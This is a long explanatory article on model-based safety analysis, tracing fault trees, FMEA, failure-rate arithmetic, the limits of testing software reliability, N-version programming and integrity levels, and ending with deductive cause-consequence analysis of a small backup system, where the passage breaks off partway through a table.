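# Model-based safety analysis of whole systems and its use for measuring risk in AI

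## Hazards, fault trees and failure rates: the 1960s to the 1980s

Model-based safety analysis is a way of working out how a technical system can become dangerous and how probable that is. An engineer describes the system's software, hardware, surroundings and possible failures in one formal model, and a computer searches the model for combinations of faults that could make the system dangerous. Engineers have developed the approach since about 2000 for railways, aircraft and cars. More recently, researchers have applied it to systems that contain neural networks, and some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence use numerical limits on risk taken from it. Its vocabulary and arithmetic come from missile, aircraft and nuclear engineering between the 1960s and the 1980s, when people drew up the models by hand as tables and diagrams.

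A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm, such as a train on an unsecured crossing. This is a hazard even when the road is empty and no accident happens. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can both deserve attention. A failure mode is a specific way a component can fail. A sensor, for example, can send no signal or report a train that is not there. What counts as a failure mode depends on which part of the system the engineer is responsible for. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a textbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of a valve that cannot open. This is a failure mode for the valve's designer, an effect for the designer of its actuator, and a cause for the engineer in charge of the fuel supply.

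The failure rate, written λ, is the expected number of failures per hour from a component that still works. If the rate is constant, we can find the probability of failure within a time t by dividing t into k short slices. The component survives each slice with probability 1 − λt/k and all k slices with probability (1 − λt/k)^k, which approaches e^(−λt) as the slices shrink. The probability that it has failed by time t is therefore 1 − e^(−λt). A sensor with a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour fails within 100 hours with probability 0.00995. The approximation λt gives 0.01, and Vesely and colleagues put its error below 5% as long as the probability stays under 0.1.

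A constant rate ignores early failures from bad manufacture and late ones from wear. Some components also fail only when they are called on to operate, so engineers give them a probability of failure per demand instead. The handbook's table of typical values gives a pump a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to start on demand, with a range from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³. According to the handbook, extreme precision "is not believed", and the method needs only order-of-magnitude values.

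### From component to effect

In a simple example, a level crossing has two sensors and a controller. Each sensor reports approaching trains, and the controller lowers the barriers as soon as either sensor reports one. The hazard is a train on the crossing while the barriers are up. The example leaves out the barrier motors and the power supply for now.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards. The analyst lists the components, lists the failure modes of each, and asks what every single one would do to the whole system. Vesely and colleagues grade the effects as negligible, marginal (the system degrades but remains available), critical (the system loses its function) or catastrophic (people may be injured or killed). For the crossing, the table looks like this:

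| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 or 2 | Sends no signal | The other sensor still reports the train | Marginal |
| Sensor 1 or 2 | Reports a train that is not there | Barriers close and road traffic waits | Marginal |
| Controller | Does not lower the barriers | Train on an open crossing | Catastrophic |
| Controller | Never raises the barriers | Road stays closed | Critical |

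The controller stands out because its failure alone produces the hazard. Separating failures into modes can also change the calculated probability. In a worked example from the handbook, two amplifiers run in parallel and each fails with probability 10⁻³. If the system failed only when both amplifiers did, its failure probability would be 10⁻⁶. But 5% of each amplifier's failures are short circuits, which disable both amplifiers. Another 5% are in other modes that the analyst cautiously assumes have the same effect. Each amplifier therefore contributes two probabilities of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the total for the pair is 2 × 10⁻⁴, two hundred times the 10⁻⁶ estimate.

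FMEA examines failures one at a time, so it misses the effects of combined failures. Ten components with three failure modes each fill thirty rows. The same components allow 405 pairs of failures in different components and 3,240 triples, and no team will write a row for each. For the crossing, the table lists a silent sensor as marginal but has no row for two silent sensors.

### From hazard to causes

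Fault tree analysis works backward from a single hazard. The analyst identifies its immediate causes, then the causes of each of those, until only component failures remain. The result is a diagram with two basic kinds of junction. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur together.

At the crossing, the barriers stay up in front of a train if the controller receives a signal and does not act on it, OR if no signal reaches the controller. No signal reaches the controller if sensor 1 is silent AND sensor 2 is silent. With C for the controller's failure, S1 and S2 for the silent sensors, a plus sign for OR and a dot for AND, the whole tree reads

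H = C + S1 · S2

Vesely and colleagues insist that analysts work down a fault tree one small step at a time. An analyst who jumps from "the barriers stay up" to "no sensor reported the train" leaves out the controller, whose failure is the worst in the system.

A minimal cut set is a set of component failures that, according to the fault tree, causes the hazard but would not if any one of them were removed. The crossing has two, {C} and {S1, S2}. The set {C, S1} also causes the hazard, but it is not minimal because C alone is enough. These sets are easy to see in a small tree, but larger trees repeat the same component in several branches, so the analyst has to multiply out the gates and remove the redundant terms. The handbook does this for a reactor's water supply with a valve (C) and two pumps (A and B). Its tree expands to six products: A·C, A·B, B·C, A·B again, C, and A·B·C. C makes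 the other products containing it redundant, and only one copy of A·B is needed, which leaves C + A·B. The water stops if the valve closes or if both pumps stop, which is the same logic as at the crossing.

### Multiplying and adding

The cut-set formula turns the minimal cut sets into a probability. It multiplies the failure probabilities within each set and adds up the products:

P(H) ≤ Σ Π P(δ)

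Here δ is a single component failure, the product runs over the failures in one minimal cut set, and the sum runs over all minimal cut sets. In *Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis*, Güdemann and Ortmeier (2010) give this formula as an upper bound on the probability of the hazard.

Suppose that technicians inspect the crossing every 100 hours and that nobody notices a failure in between. The sensors have a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and the controller one of 10⁻⁶. Just before an inspection, each sensor has failed with probability 0.01 and the controller with probability 0.0001. The probability that the next train meets open barriers is then at most

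0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002

The controller is a hundred times more reliable than a sensor but still accounts for half of the total. Inspecting every 50 hours halves the controller's contribution and cuts the sensors' contribution to a quarter, which lowers the total to 0.000075. Engineers used such calculations mostly to compare designs and to see where money would help.

The formula assumes that failures are rare and independent. They must be rare because the sum counts some cases twice. At the crossing, it double-counts the case in which the controller and both sensors have all failed, which has a probability of only one in a hundred million. But if the controller failed half the time and each sensor nine times in ten, the sum would be 1.31, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Vesely and colleagues find that the sum is generally within 10% of the true value when it is below 0.1, and the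 error overstates the probability of failure.

Wrongly assuming that failures are independent usually makes the calculated probability too low, so the "upper bound" no longer holds. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 assumes that the failure of one sensor doesn't change the other's chance of failing. But if one technician calibrates both sensors, and one sensor failure in ten comes from a mistake that disables both, that mistake alone has probability 0.001. The total rises to about 0.0012, six times the earlier result, although each sensor is as reliable as before. If every sensor failure had a shared cause, the total would be about 0.01, fifty times the earlier result, and the second sensor would be useless.

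Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the handbook's method, analysts label each component with its manufacturer, location, maintenance crew and so on, then look for minimal cut sets whose members all share a label. They must then judge which of these sets could really fail from a common cause, a step Vesely and colleagues call the hardest and slowest. When a system has no single point of failure but strong dependencies remain, they consider the computed probabilities suitable for comparing designs but not as absolute figures. This is a major limitation, because people most want absolute figures for redundant systems of this kind.

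### Missiles, reactors and aircraft

Fault trees were first developed to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman, a nuclear intercontinental missile of the US Air Force. *Fault Tree for Safety*, a Boeing guide for the company's aircraft engineers, credits Bell Telephone Laboratories and gives the year as 1962. Ericson (1999), in a slide history of the method, names H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs and dates their work to about 1961. David Haasl of Boeing saw a wider use for the technique in 1963, and from 1964 Boeing applied it to the entire missile system. According to Vesely and colleagues, including Haasl, three trees were enough, one each for inadvertent programmed launch, accidental motor ignition and "fault launch". Boeing then adapted the method to aircraft, including its planned supersonic airliner.

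NASA, by contrast, gave up on numerical probabilities because an early calculation showed a very low chance of mission success, according to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). It relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first large-scale use of fault trees together with event trees. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Fault trees can supply the probabilities at the branches. The study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years.

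In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis examined the study for the commission. It could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but it was certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. The standard procedure for error ranges, described in the 1981 handbook, shows how this can happen. The analyst draws each failure rate at random from a plausible range, recomputes the tree many times, and reports the spread of the results. The spread reflects uncertainty about the numbers in the tree, but not about causes missing from it, however likely they are. The review group nevertheless recommended that the commission use fault and event trees more widely, and the handbook cites this recommendation as a reason it was written. NASA reports that the nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

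An acceptance threshold is the highest failure probability that an authority declares tolerable in advance. The best-known one comes from civil aviation. Under 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (advisory circular 25.1309-1A), a catastrophic failure condition should have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The corresponding European guidance derives this figure from the accident record. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. New designs should do no worse, which allows 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Regulators then assumed, by convention and not from a count, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹.

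The threshold of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to one failure condition of one large aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls, averaged over a flight. It does not set the aircraft's permitted crash rate, cover pilots' errors or assign a failure rate to software. It corresponds to one event in about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so no test programme can confirm it directly. Engineers instead calculate the probability by multiplying the failure probabilities of independent units. If two such units each fail with probability 3 × 10⁻⁵ in a one-hour flight, the probability that both fail is 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, just inside the limit. If only one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both units, that probability rises to about 3 × 10⁻⁸, thirty times the limit.

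### What the analyst must foresee

A fault tree contains only the faults that the analyst found credible. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a designer who considers only events with a probability of 10⁻³ or more, duplicates the components, and calculates a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. The omitted events, with a probability of 10⁻⁴ each, are now the main source of risk, and the system is a hundred times more likely to fail than the designer believes. Careless calculations of this kind produce what the handbook calls absurd results, such as 10⁻¹⁶. The omitted event can be routine maintenance. If a system has a hardware failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per month and technicians switch it off for a five-minute check every month, the check makes it unavailable about a hundred times more often than hardware failure does.

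Boeing asked its analysts to foresee "not only grossly probable events but many possible events", and recommended that they consult experts from other disciplines. That helps, but Güdemann and Ortmeier still consider dependence on the engineer's foresight the weakness of the traditional methods. They say this weakness grows as hardware and software become more complex.

An analyst who has thought of every cause must still get the fault tree's logic right by hand. *Model-based Reliability and Safety* (Höfig, Joanni and colleagues, 2018), by engineers at Siemens and Bosch, describes a real control system with two channels, each of which can steer the other's actuators over a cross link. The engineers' classic fault tree looked tidy, but they needed a while to be sure it was the one they wanted. The full application had further hazards, each with its own tree. A change in the design makes a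 new system, as Vesely and colleagues point out, and the analysis has to start again.

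## Why software received integrity levels instead of failure rates: 1985 to 2000

The failure rates in a fault tree describe components that age, break or suffer damage, and software does none of these. A mistake in a program is there from the day of delivery and is in every copy. Suppose the controller at the level crossing runs a program that counts the axles of an approaching train, and the counter returns to zero after 255. A train with exactly 256 axles then registers as no train, and the barriers stay up. Replacing the controller would make no difference, and a second controller with the same program would fail on the same train. Engineers call such failures systematic, in contrast to the random failures of hardware. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) quotes the definition from the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, under which a systematic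 failure has a certain cause that only a change to the design, documentation or similar factors can eliminate.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, treat the program as fixed and the inputs from its surroundings as random, which gives software a probability of failure. If each input triggers a fault with probability p, then n inputs produce at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For example, if a train with 256 axles triggers the fault and one train in 100,000 has that many, p is 10⁻⁵, and the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 trains is 9.5%. The same program never fails on a branch line that only short trains use, so the probability of failure depends on both the program and its surroundings.

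### Therac-25 and Ariane 5

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for cancer treatment. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) counts six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three patients died and three were severely injured (Güdemann, 2011, *Qualitative and Quantitative Formal Model-Based Safety Analysis*). The manufacturer, AECL, had done a fault tree analysis in 1983 (Computing Cases, *System Safety*). But the first safety analysis of the machine left out the software, although safety depended almost entirely on it (*The Therac-25 Incidents*). When problems started, the investigators assumed the hardware was at fault and examined nothing else.

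Leaving software out of a fault tree gives the same total as assigning it a failure probability of zero. Adding it as a single box is only slightly better. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes an analysis in which AECL did include software and counted any combination of software faults as one event, without asking how or why they might arise. This is cautious in one respect, because the analysts assumed that faulty software would do nothing to limit the damage it had started. But a single box doesn't help find the sequence of inputs that leads to an overdose, and there is no table of typical values for its probability.

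After the accidents, AECL added a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. In a fault tree, a software error that could cause an accident by itself becomes one input of an AND gate, so an accident now also requires the circuit to fail. This only helps if the circuit is independent. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain in use.

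The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 for a different reason. Its developers had reused software from Ariane 4 that, in Güdemann's account, was well tested and reliable. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, a variable overflowed, and the error eventually set off the self-destruct mechanism. An engineer could have approved the hardware on inspection, since no part had worn out, and the software on its record. According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents arise this way, from omissions in the requirements and mishandled environmental conditions, and the Therac-25 was unusual in that coding errors played a part.

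### How much testing a claim needs

One way to get a number for software is to run it and count the failures. Suppose a customer wants evidence that a program fails on no more than a fraction p of its inputs, and a tester runs n randomly chosen inputs without seeing a failure. If the true failure probability were p or higher, a clean run of this length would occur with probability at most (1 − p)^n. The tester decides how small this must be, calls the limit α, and requires

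(1 − p)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/α) / (−ln(1 − p)). For small p the denominator is almost exactly p, so

n ≥ ln(1/α) / p approximately

At 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and ln(100) is about 4.6. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 inputs therefore takes about 4,600 failure-free tests, and one in 10,000 takes about 46,000. The same formula works with hours in place of inputs. Demonstrating civil aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure would take about 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years. A thousand computers working in parallel would need 525 years, and even 50% confidence would take one computer 79,000 years. If the program fails during the test, the run ends. The programmers can repair the fault, but the repair may introduce a new one, so the tester has to build confidence in the changed program.

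Butler and Finelli calculate that if the required failure probability is 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for a first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also examine whether debugging records can shorten the wait. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last alone would take 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found similar diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. The total time on test was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure at the 40th failure, and 70 times at the 130th. Programmers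 repair the faults that show up most often early on, and each remaining fault contributes little to the failure rate and takes a long time to find.

Testing faster than real time helps a great deal when a system is idle between inputs. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs per second, so a tester has little idle time to skip. But if a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula brings the same requirement down to 1.3 years. Emergency shutdown systems in nuclear reactors are closer to the second case, because they act only when something else has gone wrong. If simulating one emergency takes a minute, the 46,000 tests for a claim of 10⁻⁴ per demand take 32 days. British nuclear guidance cited by Littlewood and Strigini did not allow a claim better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, so plants needed separate protection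 to reach a lower total probability of failure.

The formula also assumes that the test inputs resemble those in operation and that the tester notices every wrong answer. For example, no number of tests on Ariane 4 trajectories would have justified a claim about Ariane 5. Littlewood and Strigini looked back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and wrote that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, which made doubts about the simulator and the reference answers more important.

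The 10⁻⁹ target is hardly excessive. Littlewood and Strigini point out that, for just one of the many critical systems on board, it amounts to about a 10% chance of a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They also accept that very reliable software can exist. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for that reliability came from many copies in long use, and an authority that has to approve a new aircraft has no such evidence.

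### Programs written by separate teams

N-version programming applies the redundancy used in hardware to software. Several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and a voter takes the majority answer. Butler and Finelli illustrate its appeal with three versions that each fail once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, the probability that two versions fail together is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one execution per second. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere between zero and about 10⁻².

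In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

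Of the 27 versions, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% level.

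Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one missed one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Littlewood and Strigini explain that versions can fail together even if nobody copied, because some inputs are harder than others. One version's failure suggests that the input is hard, so the next version is more likely to fail too. Suppose one input in a hundred is hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the rest. Each version then fails with probability 0.001, and treating failures as independent would give a probability of 10⁻⁶ that two versions fail together. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times higher.

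Knight and Leveson were careful about the scope of their result, which came from one problem and from programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and they did not claim that N-version programming is useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 generated programs, 48 passed the entry test. These failed together on 429 of a million inputs, where 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Ron and colleagues then had every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. This is a useful reduction, but with independent failures the average for a group would have been less than one per million inputs. Ron and colleagues trace many shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts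 of the specification, while Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared failures in their experiment came from the specification.

Even a more favourable experiment could not have justified multiplying the versions' failure rates to claim 10⁻⁹ per hour. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and fail together at 10⁻⁷. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, over 300 times too low. Experiments can reveal a strong dependence between versions that fail fairly often, but they can't rule out a weak dependence between versions that almost never fail. At these rates, even a weak dependence is enough to exceed the target.

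### Rigour in place of a rate

DO-178, the aviation industry's guidelines for software, set no failure rate for software. It reports, in a passage that Littlewood and Strigini quote, that methods of estimating the probability of remaining errors had been examined and that none gave figures trustworthy enough for certification. Developers instead have to show how carefully they worked, and the software's integrity level determines how much rigour is required. Under the 1992 edition, DO-178B, the levels run from A, for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety.

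As an example of this rigour, level A requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the crossing controller lowers the barriers when sensor 1 OR sensor 2 reports a train, three tests are enough: neither sensor reports, only the first reports, and only the second reports. These tests would catch a programmer's mistake of typing AND instead of OR. But unless somebody had thought to write a requirement about long trains, they would not reveal that a train with 256 axles disappears from the count.

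IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems that appeared between 1998 and 2000, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each comes with a range of permitted failure probabilities for the safety function as a whole:

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour, in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
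| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers calculate whether the design keeps random hardware failures within the range, but for software they apply the development and testing techniques that the standard recommends for the level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, while another part of the same standard acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

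No one has measured the failure rate of software built by the SIL 3 techniques, so the table doesn't justify entering 10⁻⁷ per hour for it in a fault tree. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that it was "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following the recommended practices proves about the finished system. A method's good record doesn't guarantee that the next product will meet its target either. If a method has succeeded on n projects out of n, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still one chance in twelve that the eleventh product misses its target.

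Some engineers drew the opposite conclusion from the same arguments. They said that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, DO-178B was right not to ask for it. Khlaaf goes further and considers measuring software safety through random failures infeasible and a distraction from the design problems that cause systematic failures. This is persuasive advice on finding faults, since a failure rate would not have led anyone to the overflow in Ariane 5, but it doesn't help an authority decide whether the whole aircraft meets its limit. Littlewood and Strigini argue that if that limit comes from a risk analysis, it also has to cover failures caused by design.

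### What prior evidence can save

The testing formula uses only the test results. A developer who has also proved parts of the program correct, or kept it very simple, may reasonably expect some credit for this. With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can give that credit by stating a degree of belief before testing, called a prior, and updating it with the results. But the assessor would have to state a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people hold beliefs that detailed.

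Conservative Bayesian inference, which reliability researchers developed after 2000, asks for less. In its simplest form the assessor gives one number, θ, the probability that the program has no faults that could ever make it fail. Littlewood and Strigini consider this the claim that good development practice actually supports, since its purpose is to avoid or remove faults altogether. The remaining belief, 1 − θ, goes where it does the most damage to the claim. That is at a failure probability just above the limit p, because such a program violates the limit and is also the hardest to catch. After n tests without a failure, the probability that the program meets the limit is then at least

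θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n)

For a limit of 10⁻⁴ per demand and a final probability of 99%, the number of clean tests depends on θ as follows:

| Prior belief θ that the program is fault-free | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 68,000 |
| 0.50 | 46,000 |
| 0.90 | 24,000 |
| 0.98 | 7,000 |
| 0.99 | 0 |

A prior of 0.9 cuts the testing roughly in half compared with the 46,000 from the earlier formula, although the two 99% figures don't mean quite the same thing. The proportion saved is the same at every limit, so with a prior of 0.9, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour still requires 2.4 billion hours of testing, or about 274,000 years. With a prior of 0.99, no tests are needed because the assessor already believes the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini ran into the same problem with full priors in 1993. In their examples, an observer could accept a median time to failure of a million hours after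 1,000 hours of testing only by starting with a 46% to 50% belief that the program would survive a million hours.

The assessment then depends on the evidence for θ. Formal proof can provide strong evidence, but a proof can contain errors, and it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. With records of how often this happens, assessors could base θ on more than confidence in their own methods. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting statistics on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

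## One model of software, hardware, failures and environment: 1999 to 2008

An engineer can't determine from an integrity level what a correct program will do when a sensor stops sending data, or whether a backup will take over in time. In the late 1990s, researchers began to describe the whole system in a formal language and use a computer to derive the dangerous combinations of failures. Ideally, the developer and the safety engineer share one model, so that the engineer doesn't have to start the analysis again when the design changes. How much they shared in practice varied greatly, according to Güdemann.

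Güdemann and Ortmeier explain their version of the method with a small backup system. Two sensors, S1 and S2, measure the same input. A primary arithmetic unit, A1, receives both signals and computes the output. A backup unit, A2, receives only the signal from S2 and is idle at first. If A1 stops producing output, a monitor switches it off and activates A2. The hazard is that the system produces no output.

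### Failure logic and failure injection

In failure logic modelling, the engineer writes down how each component passes on failures. For A2, the rule might be that its output is missing if the signal from S2 is missing, if A2 fails, or if its activation fails. A computer follows these rules from component to component and assembles the fault tree. HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies) has used this method since 1999. The engineer connects components through input and output ports, and the tool generates fault trees and FMEA tables. Its trees keep the hierarchy of the system, so a reader can follow a failure up through the subsystems.

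AltaRica, a formal language from the same year, gives each component a set of states and represents a failure as an event that changes the state. Its graphical libraries of ready-made components made it convenient. But the early language did not allow models in which failures spread in a circle, and control systems contain many such loops. In the backup system, for example, the monitor reacts to A1 and can also switch A1 off.

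Failure logic works well when engineers know their components and want to see how far a failure spreads. But its rules describe only departures from correct behaviour, so the analysis can't reveal a design that is dangerous even when every component meets its specification. Engineers must also know beforehand how each component reacts to a missing or late signal, which is often uncertain for software.

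In failure injection, the engineer models what the system does when everything works, then adds failures. A model checker, a program that explores every state the model can reach, determines whether the hazard is among them. Bozzano and Villafiorita developed a failure-injection tool, FSAP/NuSMV-SA (2003), in the European research project ESACS. It has a library of simple failures, such as a stuck or inverted bit, and inserts them into the model automatically. In the successor project, ISAAC, researchers extended the tool and also added failures by hand to models in SCADE, a graphical environment for developing safety-critical software. Güdemann and his colleagues could find dangerous runs with SCADE's own checker but could not prove that there were none. Deductive cause-consequence analysis (DCCA), which researchers in Augsburg introduced in 2005, is another failure-injection method.

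Because the model contains the system's behaviour, the search can find effects that nobody wrote down as a rule, including dangerous runs in which nothing fails. It can also show that a combination of failures is dangerous only in a certain order. However, the model is larger, and every added detail multiplies the number of states, so engineers have to simplify the software and round off quantities such as speed and position. These tools also often generate flat fault trees, which list the combinations of failures directly under the hazard, without the intermediate steps that HiP-HOPS preserves.

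### Building the extended system model

The engineer first models normal behaviour, describing each component of the backup system as a small state machine. A2 has three states: idle, producing output, and active without output. It leaves the idle state when the monitor activates it, and then produces output for as long as S2 delivers a signal. The monitor has a normal state and a degraded state. It enters the degraded state when A1's output stops, and stays there because a reset would need someone outside the system. Each sensor has two states, and A1 has four (starting, producing output, producing none, and off). All the machines step at the same time.

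Güdemann advises engineers to model only the important effects of the software, not its code, because including the full code would make the number of states unmanageable and other techniques are better at proving that an algorithm is correct.

The engineer next models the environment, starting with time. The sensors deliver a signal every 10 milliseconds, so each step of the model represents 10 milliseconds. The model of the backup system needs little else from the environment, but a model of a train would also need the train's position, speed and braking, each rounded to a finite number of values. The engineer can already check that the system, once started, always produces output as long as nothing fails.

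The engineer then adds the failure modes, of which this example has six. Either sensor can go silent, either arithmetic unit can stop producing output, and the activation of A2 can fail. The monitor can fail by missing a loss of output or by switching to A2 when A1 is working. For each failure mode, the engineer adds a failure automaton, a small state machine that tracks whether the failure mode is present. The simplest has two states, "yes" and "no". If it can switch between them at any step, the failure is transient, which suits a sensor that suffers temporary interference. If it can never leave "yes", the failure is persistent, which suits broken hardware. More elaborate automata can include a repair after a certain time, or let one failure trigger another to represent a common cause. The engineer doesn't have to assign probabilities at this stage, because the model checker tries every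 possible sequence.

The engineer models a failure's effect in the state machine of the affected component, not in the failure automaton. For example, suppose the monitor sends its activation signal in step 3. Normally, A2 then produces output from step 4. If the failure mode "activation fails" is present in step 3, A2 stays idle. If the failure first appears in step 4, it has no effect, because the activation is already over.

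Adding failures to the model must not change how it behaves when no failure occurs. The engineer adds the condition "and the failure is absent" to the original transitions that the failure affects, and allows the new transitions only when the failure is present. As long as every failure automaton stays in "no", the model then behaves exactly as before. Güdemann proves that this still holds after the engineer has added any number of failure modes one after another. Without the rule, an engineer could accidentally repair or damage the design while adding failures, and so analyse a different system. One failure can hide another in the same component, so the engineer either gives one of them priority or lets the checker try both.

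The result is the extended system model, which contains the normal behaviour, the environment, the failure modes and their effects. The backup system's model is tiny, with at most 6,144 states, because its components have 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 96 combinations of states and its six two-state failure automata have 2⁶ = 64.

### Minimal critical sets

DCCA searches this model for the sets of failure modes that can cause the hazard. Let Δ be the set of all failure modes and Γ any selection from it. Γ is critical for the hazard H if

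SYS ⊨ E(Γ̄ U H), where Γ̄ = ⋀ ¬δ for all δ in Δ \ Γ

SYS is the extended system model, and ⊨ means that the statement after it is true of the model. E means "there is a run", U means "until", and Γ̄ means that every failure mode outside Γ is absent. Γ is therefore critical if the system has at least one run in which no failure mode outside Γ appears before the hazard does. To test the set {A1 fails, A2 fails}, the engineer excludes the four other failure modes and has the checker search for a run without output. The checker finds one and prints it step by step.

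A minimal critical set is a critical set with no smaller critical set inside it. It serves the same purpose as a minimal cut set, but the computer derives it from the system's behaviour and doesn't need a fault tree. If engineers can prevent at least one failure mode in every minimal critical set, the modelled system can't reach the hazard. Güdemann and Ortmeier cite proofs that DCCA misses no critical combination and that every combination it reports can lead to the hazard in some run of the model. A fault tree can also cover every cause, but it may be too pessimistic, for instance by listing a single failure as sufficient when the hazard needs two.

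If a set of failure modes is critical, every larger set that contains it is also critical, so the engineer doesn't have to check those. The formula excludes the failure modes outside Γ but doesn't require those inside Γ to happen, so adding a failure mode to Γ leaves the run that led to the hazard possible. This holds even when one failure can cancel the effect of another. At the level crossing, a controller that never raises the barriers would protect road users even if both sensors sent no signal. The set of all three failures is still critical, because it allows the case where the controller works and the sensors don't.

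The procedure starts with the empty set, to check whether the design is safe when nothing fails, and then works up to larger sets. Sets of one failure mode cover the main purpose of an FMEA, and larger sets correspond to the cut sets of a fault tree. For the backup system, the empty set and the six single failures are harmless if a brief interruption doesn't count. Of the 15 pairs, eight are critical. Only two sets of three contain no critical pair, and neither is critical. That makes 24 checks, although six failure modes form 64 sets. In the worst case, the number of checks still doubles with every added failure mode, as *Design Time and Run Time Formal Safety Analysis using Executable Models* (Habermaier, 2017) acknowledges. Twenty failure modes form more than a million sets.

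These are the eight minimal critical sets of the backup system:

| Failure modes | How the output stops | Necessary order |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 fail | Neither unit produces output | None |
| A1 and the monitor fail | A1 stops and the monitor doesn't switch | Monitor first, or both together |
| A1 fails, activation of A2 fails | The monitor switches but A2 stays idle | A1 first |
| A1 and S2 fail | A2 takes over but has no input | None |
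| Monitor and A2 fail | The monitor switches off a working A1, and A2 produces nothing | None |
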